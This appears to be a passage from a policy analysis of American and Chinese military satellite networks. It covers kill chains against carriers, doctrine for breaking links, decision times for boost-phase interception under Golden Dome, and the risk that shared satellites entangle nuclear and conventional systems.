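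A second relay system, the Space Data Network Backbone, is moving faster. SpaceX won a $2.29 billion contract for it in May, and the Air Force Department calls it "government-owned and controlled". In November the department reported three launches in two weeks and promised regional service by the end of the year and global service in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Fast-Tracks Space Data Network Backbone* (2026).

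Government ownership should prevent a repeat of the dispute over who had restricted Ukraine's Starshield terminals, but it does less to reduce dependence on one supplier. SpaceX is building the Backbone and the first aircraft-tracking satellites, and it also launches the SDA's satellites. A fault in a shared design could affect several systems, just as the Starlink outage of July 2025 affected every unit at the front.

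### How China could hit a moving carrier

China's satellites serve the opposite purpose, keeping American ships far from its coast. TWZ's *China's growing armada of spy satellites is pushing Space Force* quotes an American speaker who said that China had fewer than 100 satellites in 2013 and now has about 1,900. More than 500 of them are remote-sensing satellites, which the speaker said are meant "to cue their long-range fire weapons". That is probably too broad, since remote sensing is also used for weather forecasting, mapping and commercial photography, although commercial images of a carrier can be as useful for targeting as military ones.

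China also has satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where each stays above one point on the equator and can watch the western Pacific continuously. One of them, Yaogan-41, launched in December 2023, carries a telescope that analysts at CSIS thought might be able to follow objects the size of a car. Cloud would block its view, but China has put a radar satellite, which works through cloud, in a similarly high orbit.

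The missiles are ballistic, meaning that a rocket throws the warhead high above the atmosphere and it falls towards the target. The Pentagon credits the DF-21D with a range of about 1,500 km and the DF-26 with about 4,000 km, enough to reach Guam. To hit a carrier with a DF-26, Chinese forces would need to complete a sequence like this:

1. Satellites flying in formation pick up the radar pulses of a group of ships and calculate its position from the tiny differences in when each satellite receives them.
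2. A camera or imaging radar shows which ship is the carrier and which is, say, a tanker.
3. Further satellites, aircraft or ships keep the track up to date.
4. A headquarters combines the reports, a commander approves the attack and the launcher receives the coordinates.
5. The missile flies for nearly 20 minutes and receives a new position on the way.
6. The warhead's own sensor finds the carrier in the last part of the fall and steers towards it.

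A carrier at 30 knots covers 28 km in half an hour. If the missile launches ten minutes after the last sighting and flies for 20 more, the ship could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 km² when the warhead arrives. If the missile received a new position two minutes before impact, the ship would have moved less than 2 km from there by the time the warhead arrived. As with the truck-mounted launcher, a quick launch helps little without such an update, and a satellite or aircraft must be in the right place at the right time to provide it.

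China fired both types of missile into the South China Sea in August 2020. A retired Chinese colonel later said they had hit a moving ship, which nobody outside China has confirmed. The Houthis have since hit merchant ships with anti-ship ballistic missiles, but at much shorter range, and the ships were slow and many broadcast their positions. These attacks show that the last step is possible, but they are little evidence that the first five would work against a carrier that switches off its radars, changes course, sends out decoys and has escorts that can shoot at the warhead.

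### Winning by breaking the links

The American side has many chances to stop that sequence, and Chinese strategists think about American strikes in the same way. China's 2015 defence white paper said its forces would aim to win "system-vs-system operations featuring information dominance, precision strikes and joint operations". The closest study in English, Jeffrey Engstrom's *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (RAND, 2018), draws on Chinese military writings that describe war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, headquarters, weapons and supplies. According to these writings, a force can win by paralysing the enemy's system, even if many enemy ships and aircraft survive.

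Engstrom finds four kinds of target in the texts. The invented examples in the right-hand column apply them to an American attack on a Chinese warship.

| What Chinese forces would try to disrupt | Possible attack |
|---|---|
| The flow of information | Jam the link that carries the warship's position |
| Essential functions, such as command or reconnaissance | Blind the satellite that tracks the warship |
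| The way the parts are joined together | Destroy a ground station that connects several networks |
| The enemy's timing | Feed in false tracks, so that staff lose an hour checking them |

The fourth kind of attack makes people distrust the data they have to rely on, and it does not require destroying anything. An American officer who has seen three false warships in a morning will hesitate over the next one. Moving data in a fraction of a second does not protect against this.

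By 2022 the Pentagon was describing a newer Chinese concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", in which commanders use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American system, then strike them with whatever force is best placed. The concept looks similar to CJADC2, though its targets are different.

Such doctrine describes what officers would like to be able to do. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and attacking a network is hard in practice because the attacker has to know which links matter, and the links in a kill web change during the battle. Even so, China has bought the equipment that the doctrine calls for, including jammers and missiles that can destroy satellites. It tested such a missile on one of its own weather satellites in 2007, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

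American plans follow similar ideas. The US Navy's 2024 *Navigation Plan* lists "counter-C5ISRT" among the capabilities it most wants, where C5ISRT covers everything from an enemy's command posts to its targeting. Admiral Aquilino's phrase "blind, see, kill" puts blinding the enemy first. The Space Force has used ground-based jammers against satellite communications for years, and in September 2026 SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* reported that it had put weapons in orbit. "Space control" can mean jamming as well as destruction, so the term does not establish what the weapons do to a satellite.

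The Chinese texts treat paralysis as a way to win the war, while the American plans are more concerned with keeping ships alive long enough to use their own missiles. In the first hours, though, the two approaches would be hard to tell apart, because each side would be trying to blind the other's satellites before its own stopped working.

### Seconds to intercept a missile

An attack on a ship usually leaves a commander some minutes to decide, but shooting down a long-range missile just after launch leaves far less time, and better software cannot add any. Intercepting missiles this early is one of the aims of Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its rocket motors are still burning. At that point the missile is bright and slower than it will be later, and it has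 not yet released its warheads or decoys.

A study group of the American Physical Society reported in 2003 that the boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts about four minutes for liquid-fuel missiles and three minutes or less for solid-fuel ones. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust only once the missile has climbed above any thick cloud, and they then need several more readings to work out where it is heading. If detection and tracking take 45 seconds, and an interceptor averages 4 km per second after it leaves its satellite, the time left for a person is the boost phase minus those 45 seconds and the interceptor's flight time.

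| Distance from interceptor to missile | Interceptor's flight | Left to decide, solid fuel (180 s) | Left to decide, liquid fuel (240 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 km | 75 s | 60 s | 120 s |
| 500 km | 125 s | 10 s | 70 s |
| 600 km | 150 s | none, 15 s too late | 45 s |

Relaying the data takes less than a second and barely changes the result. The only ways to give a person more time are to detect the launch sooner, build faster interceptors, or keep an interceptor closer to every possible launch site, which means buying many more interceptors.

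If no time is allowed for a decision, an interceptor in this example can reach a solid-fuel missile 540 km away. Covering the Earth with circles of that radius would take about 560 satellites, if the circles never overlapped. Allowing 30 seconds for a decision shrinks the radius to 420 km and raises the number of satellites to about 920. Allowing a minute raises it to about 1,800. Each of these constellations would have one interceptor within reach of one missile, so countering ten missiles launched together from the same area would take ten times as many satellites.

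The American Physical Society's group used much more detailed models and concluded that a space-based system with a realistic decision time would need a thousand or more interceptors. A government can have a person approve each shot if it pays for the extra satellites, but there will always be pressure to save that money by removing the person.

In ten seconds, a person could confirm that the software had reported a launch, but could hardly find out whether the rocket was carrying a warhead or a satellite, because both may launch from similar sites in similar directions. In September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He had minutes to think, and he was deciding what to report to his superiors, not whether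 to fire.

Supporters of automatic interception can fairly point out that mistakenly shooting down a rocket carrying a satellite does less harm than firing a nuclear missile in error. Waiting could also allow a missile to destroy a city. But a country that loses a rocket to an American weapon during a crisis may not treat the loss as an accident.

The rules of engagement for such interceptors do not appear to be public. The Pentagon's assurance that a human would stay in the loop was general and did not describe Golden Dome. The most likely arrangement resembles Auto-Special on a warship. In a crisis, a senior commander would switch on a rule such as "fire at any missile from these three areas that is heading north", and the network would apply it. Because these interceptors would defend a continent, it would be hard to claim the exemption from senior review for local defence.

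The decision is less rushed later in the flight. A missile fired from Asia takes about half an hour to reach the United States and spends most of that time coasting through space, where the existing interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to hit it. Crews at those sites have minutes to choose how many interceptors to launch, but it is hard to tell the warheads from the decoys.

### When the same satellites serve nuclear forces

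Golden Dome would need the same satellites and laser links that carry data on ordinary targets. Tranche 1 includes missile-tracking satellites and four more that will test fire control for missile defence, all joined to the relay network. If China jammed that network to stop an attack on its ships, American officers would see their missile-warning data become patchy in the middle of a war with a nuclear power, and they could not rule out that China meant to block the warnings.

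James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this mixing "entanglement". In a 2018 article in *International Security*, he argued that attacks on shared command and warning systems could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The victim might read a conventional attack as preparation for a nuclear one. It might also fear losing control of its nuclear forces, and act while it still could. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year said that the United States might consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command or warning systems.

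Plans for command networks could further mix conventional and nuclear systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of the five lines of effort in the Pentagon's JADC2 strategy. The planned Joint Fires Network node at Strategic Command would be another link between the two. Neither plan means that software could launch a nuclear weapon, but an intruder or a software fault could affect both kinds of command, and an enemy that attacked the conventional side would have no way of knowing what else it had damaged.

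China has mixed its nuclear and conventional forces even more closely. The DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and one version attacks ships. If American aircraft destroy a DF-26 launcher or the headquarters that controls it to protect a carrier, Chinese leaders may think their nuclear forces are under attack.

Better satellite tracking can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. China and Russia keep some of their nuclear missiles on trucks because they assume an enemy cannot find them all. A satellite network that can follow any truck for hours weakens that assumption, even if its owners bought it to find conventional launchers. A government that fears losing its hidden missiles has a reason to scatter them early in a crisis, or to give lower-ranking commanders permission to fire them.

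Supporters of the SDA's design reply that many small satellites make a first strike less attractive. If an armed force depends on five large satellites, an enemy gains a great deal by destroying them in the first hour of a war. Destroying ten of the 126 relay satellites in Tranche 1 would remove only 8 per cent of them, worth about $140 million. The attacker would have used ten scarce missiles, filled nearby orbits with debris that could hit its own satellites, and left most of the network working. The network's owner would also have less reason to strike first, because the network would survive an attack.

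The reply is convincing against missiles that destroy one satellite at a time. It is weaker against jamming, cyberattacks or the bombing of ground stations, which can disable many satellites at once and leave no debris in orbit. It fails against a nuclear explosion in orbit, whose radiation would damage satellites over a wide area. An American nuclear test in 1962 disabled several of the few satellites then in orbit. US officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon.

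Adding more satellites does not separate nuclear from conventional missions either. An enemy that jams a network of 500 satellites still interferes with missile warnings, even if it gains little. Separate systems would address this more directly, and the Space Force is partly moving toward them. Its current secure communications satellites carry both nuclear orders and battlefield messages, and it plans to assign the two jobs to different satellites. This will reduce the danger only if Chinese officers can tell the satellites apart and believe what the United States says about them.
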